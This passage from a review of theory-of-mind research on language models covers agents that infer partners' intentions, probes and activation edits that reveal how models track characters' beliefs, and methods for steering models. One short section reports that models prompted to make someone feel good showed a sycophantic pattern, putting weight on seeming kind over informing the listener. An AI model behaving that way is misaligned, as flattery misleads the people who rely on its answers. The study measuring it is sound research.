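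Rewards in the rock-paper-scissors game were near zero or negative while the agent was gathering information, and high once a hypothesis had passed the threshold. Versions that generated hypotheses without testing them also did worse. These results are good evidence that an accurate model of a partner can improve an agent's actions, at least when the partner has only a few possible moves. A wrong hypothesis can still predict correctly for a while. For example, "always plays rock" and "plays rock until it loses twice" predict the same moves until the partner has lost twice.

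### Training on mental states that work

It is harder to tell whether a guess has correctly predicted the next sentence of a conversation. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) judged guesses by how well the conversation turned out. They took their scenarios from *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a project that trained models on conversations of this kind. In one, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The researchers made their training data in five steps.

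1. They take the opening of a conversation, at most four turns long.
2. The model writes two descriptions of the characters' mental states, covering things such as beliefs, intentions and emotions, and two possible replies to go with each.
3. For each of the four combinations, language models play out up to four more turns.
4. Google's Gemini Flash scores how far each character achieved its goal, and the program averages the two scores.
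5. The program keeps every combination that averages at least 9, or the best one if none does.

They then trained the model to write the surviving mental states and the replies that went with them. They call the result ToMA.

This procedure doesn't reward the model for describing its partner accurately. If a false description of the other camper leads to a reply that pleases both campers, the description goes into the training data. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a mental state can have several valid interpretations. They call an interpretation useful if it helps the agent reason about its partner and reach its goals.

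The table shows goal completion on the hard scenarios, with the same model playing both characters and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, writes mental states first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on replies only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
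| Trained on both (ToMA) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Asking an untrained model to write down mental states raised its score by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Training on both mental states and replies raised scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points over training on replies alone, which suggests that the mental states add something that good example replies don't. However, ToMA also writes more before it replies. Comparing it with a model trained to write a plan that doesn't mention the partner's mind would show how much of the gain comes from the extra reasoning.

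The gains were less consistent when ToMA talked to an untrained partner. Hwang and colleagues compared ToMA with an untrained agent that also wrote mental states, pairing each with partners of four sizes. The 7B version of ToMA achieved more of its own goal than the untrained agent did with three of the partners, and the same amount with the fourth. The 3B version did better with two partners and worse with the other two.

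ToMA's successes came more often from compromise, accommodation and offering solutions. A model could learn these habits without understanding the other character any better, because the training data favours conversations in which both characters get what they want. More of ToMA's statements were also about the other character's mind (82.4% against 77.7% for the untrained 7B model). Hwang and colleagues think this suggests better inference, but these percentages don't measure whether the statements were accurate.

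The judge may also favour trained models, since *SOTOPIA-π* found that language-model judges overestimate agents trained specifically for social interaction. Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other language models and found the same general pattern. Human annotators also found GPT-5-mini's reasoning valid about 93% of the time. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one judge's bias, though all four judges could be biased towards agreeable conversations.

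### Trying out a reply before sending it

An agent can also use a model of its partner to test a reply before sending it. In *Social World Models*, Zhou and colleagues call this method Foresee and Act. The agent drafts a reply, and a language model acting as the "social world model" predicts, in the S3AP format, what would happen next, including what the partner would think and do. The agent then uses the draft and the prediction to write a final version. For example, if the model predicts that a seller would treat a buyer's planned opening offer of $454 as a starting point, the buyer might offer $400 instead.

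Zhou and colleagues tested o3, o1, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025, in both roles. Each model played 100 simulations of hard scenarios against GPT-4o. Foresee and Act raised goal completion by up to 18%, but some pairings did worse, such as Llama 4 Maverick with o1 making the predictions. Skill at conversation was also a poor guide to skill at prediction. Without help, GPT-4.1 scored 6.01 and Llama 4 Maverick 4.52, but the scores with them as world models were almost identical, at 6.34 and 6.36.

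The baseline agents sent their first draft, while agents using Foresee and Act had a second attempt. Some of the gain may therefore come from revision alone. Asking the baseline agents to revise their drafts without a prediction, or with one from an unrelated conversation, would separate the effect of revision from the effect of the prediction.

Zhou and colleagues compared S3AP records with hand-made ones for only 100 of the reworded Sally-Anne stories, and not for these conversations. To check a prediction in SOTOPIA, researchers would need a parallel run in which the agent sends its original draft, because once the agent revises the draft, the partner replies to the revised version.

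### Keeping several intentions open

*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the inverse planners' Bayesian approach to conversation. In its system, SToM ("stochastic theory of mind"), GPT-4o lists three to five intentions the partner might have and gives each a starting probability. After each of the partner's turns, GPT-4o estimates how likely that turn would be under each intention, and the system then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Qwen2.5-7B receives the updated list in its prompt and writes the reply.

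SToM also calculates how confident the agent should be:

confidence = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities) / log(number of intentions)

Confidence is 0 when all the intentions are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to be holding out for $100, willing to take $90 or keen to get rid of the chair at any price. The seller says there might be some room on the price. If the likelihoods of this remark under the three intentions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, these also become the new probabilities, and confidence is only 0.18. He then says he could do $90 for cash. If the likelihoods of this second remark are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability that he will take $90 rises to 0.92, and confidence rises to 0.71.

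When the agent has low confidence about its partner's intention, it asks questions that might reveal what the partner wants. When its confidence is high, it assumes the most likely intention is correct and pursues its own goal. At intermediate confidence, it does some of both. Xia and colleagues don't say where they set the boundaries between these levels.

They compared SToM with both Qwen2.5-7B alone and an "oracle", which was Qwen2.5-7B with the partner's true intention in its prompt at every turn. GPT-4o played the partner and judged the results.

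| | All scenarios: Goal | All scenarios: Overall | Hard scenarios: Goal | Hard scenarios: Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 | (3.02) |
| With SToM | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 | 3.14 |
| With the partner's true intention | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o alone | 8.19 | 3.76 | 6.97 | 3.46 |

Xia and colleagues report that SToM raised the Overall score by 9.0% on all scenarios and 4.1% on hard ones. The figure in brackets is calculated back from the 4.1% gain. The 9.0% gain doesn't match the table, which implies 10.2%. On hard scenarios, goal completion barely changed, so almost all of the improvement came from other dimensions.

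### Why would a guess beat the truth?

SToM's Overall score was slightly higher than the oracle's on both sets of scenarios. Xia and colleagues report differences of 0.6% and 1.7%, though their table gives 2.1% and 3.6%. They argue that uncertainty helps because an agent that knows its partner's intention follows a fixed course, while one that is still unsure explores, and so balances aims such as persuading the partner and staying on good terms. For example, a buyer who knows the seller wants $90 for a chair may go straight to haggling, but one who doesn't know may ask why it's for sale, and the two may get on better as a result.

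SToM's advantage could come from planning or conversational style rather than accurate beliefs about the partner. Its prompts include instructions on when to ask questions and when to be bold, while Xia and colleagues describe the oracle as receiving only the true intention. SToM also gives Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, a list written by GPT-4o, which is much better at these conversations. Even an inaccurate list might help the small model by indicating what to consider.

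The scores fit the rival explanation at least as well. SToM did worse than the oracle on goal completion, where knowing the partner's intention should help most. Multiplying the Overall scores by seven and subtracting the Goal scores gives the total for the other six dimensions. Across all scenarios, this total is 15.2 for Qwen2.5-7B alone, 16.8 with SToM and 16.0 with the true intention. SToM's lead over the oracle therefore comes entirely from those six dimensions, which Xia and colleagues don't report separately.

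The oracle may have lost points on Knowledge, which rewards an agent for finding things out. SToM prompts an unsure agent to ask questions, but the oracle is given its partner's intention, so it has less to discover. If this is why its Overall score was lower, that score is weak evidence about the value of uncertainty.

Another experiment supports the view that true information about the other person helps agents reach their goals. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, let GPT-3.5 and Mixtral agents see each other's goals and secrets. Goal completion rose significantly overall, but the other dimensions showed no consistent trend. When the characters were looking for a mutual friend, the agents did about as well as a single model writing both sides of the conversation. In bargaining, they did significantly worse than the single model. A buyer who knows that the seller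 will take $90 still has to decide what to offer first. Foresee and Act, which adds a planning step, helped more in competitive scenarios than in cooperative ones.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes understanding mental states as causes of behaviour from associating certain cues with certain behaviour. An agent could learn that sellers tend to respond well to sympathetic questions without working out what this particular seller wants. There is also reason to doubt SToM's likelihoods. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) systematically varied people's beliefs, desires and costs to test whether GPT-4o combines them coherently when it predicts actions, and concluded that it does not.

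None of the four studies measured how often the mental states its agents inferred during play or conversation matched the true ones. Hypothetical Minds came closest, because its hypotheses had to predict real behaviour. This accuracy is fairly easy to measure in SOTOPIA, since every character has an assigned goal. Researchers could record how much probability SToM gives the true goal after each turn, including cases where the goal is not on its list. They could then check whether the agent does better in conversations where that probability is higher.

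That would still be only a correlation, because a partner who is easy to read may also be easy to deal with. A stronger test would be to keep the list, the instructions and the level of confidence the same, but swap the probabilities so that the 0.92 belongs to a wrong intention. If the scores didn't drop, accurate attribution could not be the source of the gain. Researchers could also give the oracle the same advice about when to ask questions and when to be bold. If the oracle then scored higher than SToM, the original difference probably came from the advice.

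Testing whether uncertainty itself helps requires another change, because doubt might help simply by making the agent ask more questions. Researchers could keep the intention the agent considers most likely but replace its confidence level with one from a different conversation. The agent would then ask as many questions on average, but not necessarily when it had something to learn. If uncertainty matters for the reason Xia and colleagues give, the scores should fall.

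The answer may also depend on the model. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, asked models to act strategically on what others know instead of describing it. Models released before mid-2025 failed every task, while more recent ones matched people at modelling others. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 belong to the older group. But longer conversations still seem difficult. Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, had models play one of four characters and try to change the others' minds over five connected scenes. The ten models they tested scored 54.2% below people on average.

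## How language models represent other people's beliefs internally

The agents in the last section wrote down their guesses about a partner. A language model may also track people's beliefs without writing them down, in the numbers it computes as it reads. Researchers can check those numbers against the correct answers to questions about a story, and can change the numbers to see whether the model's answers change too.

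A model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers called activations. The model's layers add to these numbers in turn, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the last token of a story can reflect everything before it.

### Reading Noor's belief from the activations

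In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023. They used the BigToM stories, including one in which a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk. After each story they added a statement, in this case about the milk, and recorded the activations of every attention head at the final token. Each example had two labels, one for the view of an all-knowing narrator and one for the character's view, in this case Noor's.

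| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | Narrator's view | Noor's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | true | true |
| yes | oat milk | false | false |
| no | almond milk | true | false |
| no | oat milk | false | true |

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict one of these labels from the activations. Zhu and colleagues used logistic regression:

P(label is "true") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

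Here x is the list of activations from one head, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the predictions fit the labels on one set of stories. The researchers then measure accuracy on other stories.

Probes recovered the narrator's view from many heads, most accurately in the middle layers. Probes for Noor's view did no better than guessing on most heads, but were right more than 80% of the time on a small group in the middle layers.

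The table shows why Noor's view is harder to decode. The narrator's view depends only on which milk the statement names, while Noor's also depends on what she saw. A linear probe given those two facts separately could get at most three of the four rows right. Accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that these heads already contain some combination of the two, although with so many heads to choose from, a few will have scores inflated by chance.

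### What control tasks rule out

A probe can also score well because it is flexible. A probe on the residual stream of Llama-2-70B, a 2023 Meta model, has up to 16,385 parameters, while BigToM has only 200 story templates. A probe that size can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on its training stories.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed 12 models and added two controls. They first trained new probes on randomly shuffled labels for the character's view. These probes performed at chance, so the probes' flexibility alone could not explain the original results. They then compressed the activations to the few dimensions with the most variance. This left the probes with far fewer weights, but they kept most of their accuracy.

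Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the representations are structured and not by-products of spurious correlations. The controls are better evidence of structure than of the absence of spurious correlations. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the text, including spurious ones. If a phrase happened to predict what Noor believes, a probe that relied on it would do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, just like a probe that detected a representation of her belief.

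The narrator's view may be a case of this. Probes recovered it almost perfectly from most models, often from the first layers, and reached 95% accuracy even on Pythia-70M, a thousandth the size of Llama-2-70B. It seems unlikely that so small a model tracks the events in the story. The probe may be picking up something simpler, such as whether the statement names the last kind of milk mentioned.

Probes detected the character's view only in the middle layers, and their accuracy varied much more between models. It reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B but only about 60% on Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this gap to Llama-2 having seen nearly seven times as much training text. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised accuracy by up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 points for Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference to Llama-2-70B.

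Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompts in four ways that did not affect the correct answers. They added ten random tokens to the statement, added a second statement from another story, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or spelled out what the character believed at the start. They expected the first two changes to lower accuracy and the others to raise it. Even neutral changes could lower accuracy on the character's view, whereas accuracy on the narrator's view stayed fairly stable, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Ullman's altered stories had exposed the same fragility in models' answers, and Bortoletto and colleagues found it in the internal representations that precede an answer.

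### Changing the activations

An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To find out, Zhu and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations while the model answered BigToM's questions:

new activations = old activations + α × σ × θ

θ is a direction taken from a probe's weights, σ is how much the activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. They tried a random direction, the direction that makes a statement look truer to the character, and the direction that makes it look less true to the narrator. They also trained a probe to distinguish all four rows of the table, and used its direction for "true for the character, false for the narrator".

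Without any edit, Mistral passed both versions of the forward belief question in 31% of scenarios. Editing with the random direction or the character's direction made little difference, giving 32% and 29%. Pushing against the narrator's view raised the figure to 41%, and the joint direction raised it to 58%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the narrator's view normally outweighs the character's.

The next table shows how the joint direction affects Mistral and DeepSeek-7B, another small open model. Each cell gives the percentage correct on true-belief questions, then on false-belief questions.

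| | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 / 33 | 92 / 30 | 91 / 22 |
| Mistral-7B, edited | 85 / 66 | 88 / 41 | 61 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 / 47 | 77 / 48 | 64 / 50 |
| DeepSeek-7B, edited | 63 / 74 | 75 / 60 | 54 / 66 |

After the edit, every false-belief score rose and every true-belief score fell. Some of the fall came from answers the grading program could not read. But an edit that only made the models more likely to answer as if people were mistaken would produce the same pattern.

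The paired scores help separate these explanations. The two versions of a scenario have opposite right answers, so a model that ignores what Noor saw will get exactly one of them right. On forward belief questions, Mistral got exactly one right in 66% of scenarios before the edit and 35% afterwards, so its answers had become more sensitive to what she saw. For DeepSeek, the figure rose from 46% to 61%. DeepSeek got both versions right in 38% of scenarios after the edit, compared with 37% before it and 40% with a random direction. The edit seems to have improved Mistral's handling of beliefs but mostly replaced one bias with another in DeepSeek.

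Zhu and colleagues also applied the joint direction from the forward belief questions to the other two types. Mistral's score for passing both versions rose from 26% to 33% on forward action and from 16% to 22% on backward belief. DeepSeek's rose from 31% to 37% on forward action but fell from 29% to 28% on backward belief. These effects are small but suggest that, at least in Mistral, the direction captures something the three types of question share. The researchers also traced which words affected the direction most, and found that these described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed things, and whether the character saw that event.

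Bortoletto and colleagues used a method that takes less computation and needs no probes. They subtracted the model's activations for a story followed by a negative answer from those for the same story followed by a positive answer, then averaged the difference over many stories. Adding this average to the activations while the model answers makes it more likely to give the positive kind of answer. For Llama-2-70B, the method needs 80 such averages, one per layer, whereas Zhu and colleagues' approach needs 5,120 probes. Bortoletto and colleagues report significant improvements on several kinds of theory-of-mind question. They interpret the average as the direction for taking somebody else's perspective, though it would also include any other consistent difference between the two sets of answers.

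### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Neither study explains how a model gets from a story to a belief. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer Meta model from 2024. Their stories all follow one pattern. For example, Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

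When the model processes the word "coffee", it has not yet seen the question, so it cannot work out the answer in advance. Instead, it uses an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket (the "address") to a coat (the "payload"), gives the other half (the "pointer") to the owner, and later finds the coat by matching the numbers. In the model, an attention head compares the pointer at a later token with the addresses at earlier tokens and copies the payload from the one that matches.

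The model answers the question about Carla's cup in four steps.

1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", it brings together the marks for second character, second object and second drink. At the word "beer", it does the same with the three firsts.
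3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks move to the last token, the colon after "Answer". They match the marks stored at "coffee", and the model retrieves the mark "second drink". It has not yet retrieved the word itself.
4. It looks up "second drink" and retrieves "coffee".

### Swapping activations between two stories

The intermediate step through "second drink" makes the account easy to test. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on pairs of stories, copied the activations at chosen tokens from one story into the other, and recorded how the answer changed. They did this one layer at a time, with 80 pairs in each experiment.

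In one experiment, the other story introduced Carla first, filling her cup with tea, and then Bob, filling his bottle with water, while the question stayed the same. The researchers copied the activations of the final colon from this story into the original one. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the activations already encoded the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This result follows from the four steps. Carla's drink comes first in the other story, so the copied mark is "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the model had simply carried the answer forward, its output would have been "coffee" or "tea".

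Another experiment tested whether the marks are stored at the drink words. The researchers reversed the two sentences of the story and copied the activations of "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed version into the same words in the original. This changed the words' marks but not the words themselves. The model then answered that Carla believed the cup contained beer, most reliably when the activations were copied at layers 33 to 38.

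They also copied the activations of the characters and objects. This alone should have no effect, because both halves of the ticket change together and still match. When they also froze the activations at the drink words, only one half changed, and intervening at layers 20 to 34 made the model answer "beer". This is strong evidence for the account, because the account correctly predicts both when an intervention will have no effect and what effect it will have otherwise.

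### When Bob can see Carla

In the stories above, Bob doesn't see what Carla does, so if someone asks what he believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown". Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the right answer to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with another lookback. It creates a mark, which they call a visibility ID, at the new sentence and copies it to the question. When the two copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla and can use what she knows to answer the question about Bob.

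The researchers tested this with pairs of stories in which Bob either could or could not see Carla. Copying the activations of the visibility sentence from the "can" story into the "cannot" story changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only at layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer had the same effect only after layer 31. In the layers between, copying either set alone failed but copying both worked, as we would expect if the model were matching information from the visibility sentence with information from the question and answer at those layers.

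It is less clear what the model retrieves about Carla. The evidence fits her ordering ID, but Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure from stories with only two characters.

The stories are also narrow in that each has two people, two containers and two drinks in a fixed sentence pattern. Any information about who could see what is stated explicitly, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they provide no evidence about its errors. Those errors were few. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues reported that Llama scored 95.7% on stories without visibility sentences and 99% on stories with them.

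The basic stories also contain no false beliefs. Bob either knows what is in Carla's cup or doesn't know. Without the visibility sentence, asking what Carla believes the cup contains is much like asking what she put in it, so the first two lookbacks may be a general method for remembering who did what. The visibility lookback comes closer to theory of mind. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, whose characters have false beliefs.

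### A label in one place and a switch in another

Some newer experiments use texts in which a belief contradicts reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares the results of a probe on such a text with the results of interventions.

At every layer from 1 to 28, the probe, trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perfectly distinguished colour words that described a belief from those that described reality. This might suggest that the model stores "blue" with a label marking it as only Anna's belief, and uses that label to answer.

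The interventions point to a different arrangement, in which one small part of the activations holds a colour without distinguishing belief from fact. Steele and colleagues searched for the part that determines which colour the model names when asked about Anna. The same part also determined which colour the model named when asked about reality, with 89 to 95% of its full effect.

The model makes that distinction at the end of the question, where another small part of the activations works like a switch. The researchers copied this part from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then always named the colour Anna believed, not the colour from the other text. Removing this part from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2-7B, an Allen Institute for AI model, cut accuracy on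 Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

The probe may have detected only traces of the words "believes" and "in reality", which come just before the colours. The switch might still need those traces to find the right colour. But the probe's perfect accuracy didn't show that the switch existed or where it was. A researcher who edited only the colour words would have concluded that the model doesn't separate belief from reality at all.

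Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that the model has to infer. In one example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. In the models without fine-tuning, the activations that controlled these inferred beliefs largely overlapped with those that controlled stated ones.

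The interventions all used a few sentence templates and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on the painting task, but outside researchers cannot intervene on their activations or on those of the closed models released in 2026, so whether these models use the same arrangement remains unknown.

### Does irony use the same components?

If a model had a general ability to reason about minds, that ability should help with more than stories about cups and milk. For example, a listener needs to infer what a speaker really thinks to recognise an ironic remark. Linguists use the term pragmatics for this use of context to work out what someone means. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether theory of mind and pragmatics depend on the same components of a model.

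Across 48 open models, average accuracy on theory-of-mind tests correlated at 0.68 with average accuracy on pragmatics tests. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on tests of grammar and basic inference did. These results are weak evidence that the two abilities share components, because stronger models tend to do better on all tests.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore looked inside 20 of the models with a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the regions involved in theory of mind by comparing brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during closely matched control stories. In one of the stories for the language models, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out running. In its control story, a printed bus timetable has gone out of date. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about what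 someone believes. The researchers selected the units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total, and set their activations to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of the least selective units.

Removing the selected units lowered scores by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from removing the comparison units, which were the least selective, so removing the comparison units did roughly three quarters as much harm. If these figures are on the log-odds scale that such analyses normally use, 0.06 is about one and a half percentage points for a model that scores 60%.

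Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Tsvilodub and colleagues used stories about what speakers intend to communicate to identify the units they expected to be most relevant to pragmatics. They predicted that removing these units would hurt pragmatics more than general language ability, but the data did not clearly show this.

Perhaps most tellingly, removing the selected units also harmed entity tracking, a form of state tracking, about as much as it harmed the two social abilities. The components that theory of mind and pragmatics share may therefore keep track of who did what, as ordering IDs do. A model needs that record to understand a false belief or an ironic remark, but also to follow a recipe. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared social components suggestive.

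### How general is the model of minds?

A probe that reads Noor's belief shows that the activations contain that information. Edits and swaps show that the model uses it, at least for the questions the researchers asked. The claim that the language model has a general model of minds is much stronger, because it requires the same representations to work for different people, mental states and tasks without mixing them up.

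At least one model mixes up what different people know. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested two families of open models at successive stages of training. The models generally learned to answer questions about the situation before questions about false beliefs, as Yi and colleagues' emphasis on record-keeping would suggest. In each story, one character knows where the object really is. But Olmo2 13B's answers about what that character knew depended partly on what the other character knew. Its answers also changed when verbs such as "thinks", which don't imply that the thought is true, were present. A model with separate, coherent accounts of the two characters would not make either mistake.

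The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that an internal state should count as a belief only if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Steele and colleagues say their experiments don't settle whether models meet these standards. The standards are also useful for assessing the beliefs a model attributes to others. There is good evidence that models use these attributed beliefs in simple stories, but the effects of neutral rewording count against uniformity, and the answers of Olmo2 13B count against coherence.

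Testing an edit on tasks less similar to the one it came from would give better evidence that it generalizes. Zhu and colleagues transferred an edit between three types of question about the same kind of story. If the direction they found for the story about Noor's milk also changed what a model inferred about a seller's lowest price or a friend's sarcastic compliment, it would be hard to dismiss as specific to BigToM. The edit would also need to make the model more accurate about both mistaken and well-informed people, since DeepSeek's false-belief scores rose without that broader improvement.

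## Steering a model by editing the beliefs, goals or traits it attributes

The edits in the last section helped researchers find out how a model works, but people may also want to edit a model to change its behavior. A user may want to correct a chatbot that has misjudged her age, and a planner may want to know how simulated residents would react if they trusted the police more. There are three places to make such an edit.

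| Place | What changes | What should follow | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | A sentence stating a belief, goal or trait | Answers that fit the new sentence | They compare the model's choices under different wordings |
| A channel built into the architecture | A number that stands for one belief or desire | Changes only in what depends on that belief or desire | They give a simulated person the same new belief and see where that person goes |
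| Activations | The network's internal numbers, shifted in a direction linked to a trait | Replies that suit somebody with that trait | A judge matches replies to edits, or researchers measure how far a choice moves |

Anyone can edit text, with any model. Outsiders can edit activations only in open models, and a built-in channel requires a model designed to use it.

### Measuring what a prompt has changed

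Telling a model to make someone feel good edits the goal of the speaker it is playing. The replies will probably sound kinder, but it is hard to tell from reading them how far the balance between kindness and honesty has shifted. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this shift from models' outputs, using equations that psychologists had developed to explain human politeness.

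In a typical scenario, somebody has baked a cake and asks how it tasted. The model learns the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, made up of four descriptions and their negations. The equations treat the choice as a compromise:

value of a reply = w₁ × informing + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation

Informing is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true rating. Kindness is the average rating the listener would infer, since a higher rating feels better. Self-presentation measures how well the reply conveys the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. A softmax rule then turns these values into probabilities, as in inverse planning.

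Suppose the cake deserves one star and self-presentation has no weight. A listener who hears "terrible" is 90% sure of one star and gives the other 10% to two stars. A listener who hears "not amazing" thinks one, two, three and four stars are equally likely. "Terrible" then scores −0.11 for informing and 1.1 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores −1.39 and 2.5. If the weights on informing and kindness add up to 1, "terrible" is the better reply only when the weight on informing is above 0.52. Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights that best explained many such choices.

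The researchers tested Claude, Gemini and GPT models from 2024 and 2025. Two of them summarise the results in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025). By default, the reasoning models leaned towards informing. Prompts to be informative or to be kind moved the weights in the expected direction in every model family, but further than the same instructions move people. When prompted to make someone feel good, the models showed the pattern the researchers had predicted for sycophancy, putting a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on informing the listener or actually being kind.

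Training two small open models on people's or other models' preferences also changed the weights, mostly in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the training method.

These weights summarise a model's choices, but the network may not compute any such trade-off. On choices held back from the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, which are a fairly weak baseline. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human study used a scale of zero to three hearts. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) points out that models of this kind mostly explain choices among a few fixed replies, whereas a chatbot can write other replies, such as praising the icing and changing the subject. Still, researchers can use the method to measure how a prompt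 affects models whose activations they can't see.

### Simulated people with editable beliefs

Social scientists also use prompts to make models play members of the public, often to test a policy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* that these simulated people seldom revise their beliefs properly. When a researcher asks what they would think of surveillance run by the community, most models rephrase their earlier opinion. Adding a demographic label to the prompt tends to produce a stereotype of the group.

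Li and colleagues propose a framework called Generative Minds (GenMinds), which stores each person's beliefs in a graph. A language model interviews a real person about the reasons for their views and turns the answers into causal links. One interviewee said that people worry less about privacy if they know how their data is used, so the model adds a link from transparency to privacy concern. To estimate what this person would think of a more open surveillance programme, a researcher sets transparency to "high" and recalculates every belief that depends on it. In the worked example, the probability of privacy concern falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposing surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2.

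A graph lets readers check this reasoning. Opposition falls by 0.5 and privacy concern by only 0.4. If transparency affected opposition only through privacy concern, opposition could not fall by more than privacy concern does. Some other belief must also be involved, perhaps the interviewee's view that transparency helps reduce crime.

That belief also shows how the graph can misrepresent what a person said. The interviewee said that surveillance "can reduce crime by aiding investigations with more transparency", but the graph starts the chain at transparency and leaves out surveillance. Editing transparency would then have precise effects based on something the person may not have meant. PDDL-MIND's checked records had the same weakness.

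The companion proposal, RECAP, sets out how to evaluate such systems. A simulated person should have a traceable chain of beliefs, reflect differences between people and respond coherently to edits. RECAP proposes measuring how closely the model's graph resembles one drawn from a real interview, whether the model's reasoning is consistent, and whether its beliefs change sensibly after an edit.

One objection is that real people contradict themselves and invent reasons afterwards, so demanding coherence would make the simulation less realistic. Li and colleagues reply that they don't expect perfect consistency, but want a simulation to show how someone arrives at contradictory views and what would resolve the contradictions.

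Both proposals are conceptual, and Li and colleagues report no benchmark results. A program that recalculates a graph will respond coherently to edits almost by design, but it is harder to know whether the interviewee would respond the same way. Researchers could test this by telling the interviewee about an actual change in transparency and repeating the interview.

### Separate channels for beliefs and desires

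Simulated people make this kind of check easier because researchers can give them a new belief and watch what they do. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated pedestrians on a map, using a network that reads routes instead of text. The map has 24 places, four for each of six activities such as eating and studying. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may believe some places are closed, although all are open. The pedestrian picks an activity, then a place for it that they believe is open, and takes a fairly short route there.

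The network predicts the destination from the first part of the route.

1. The desire channel estimates from ten earlier walks how much the person likes each place.
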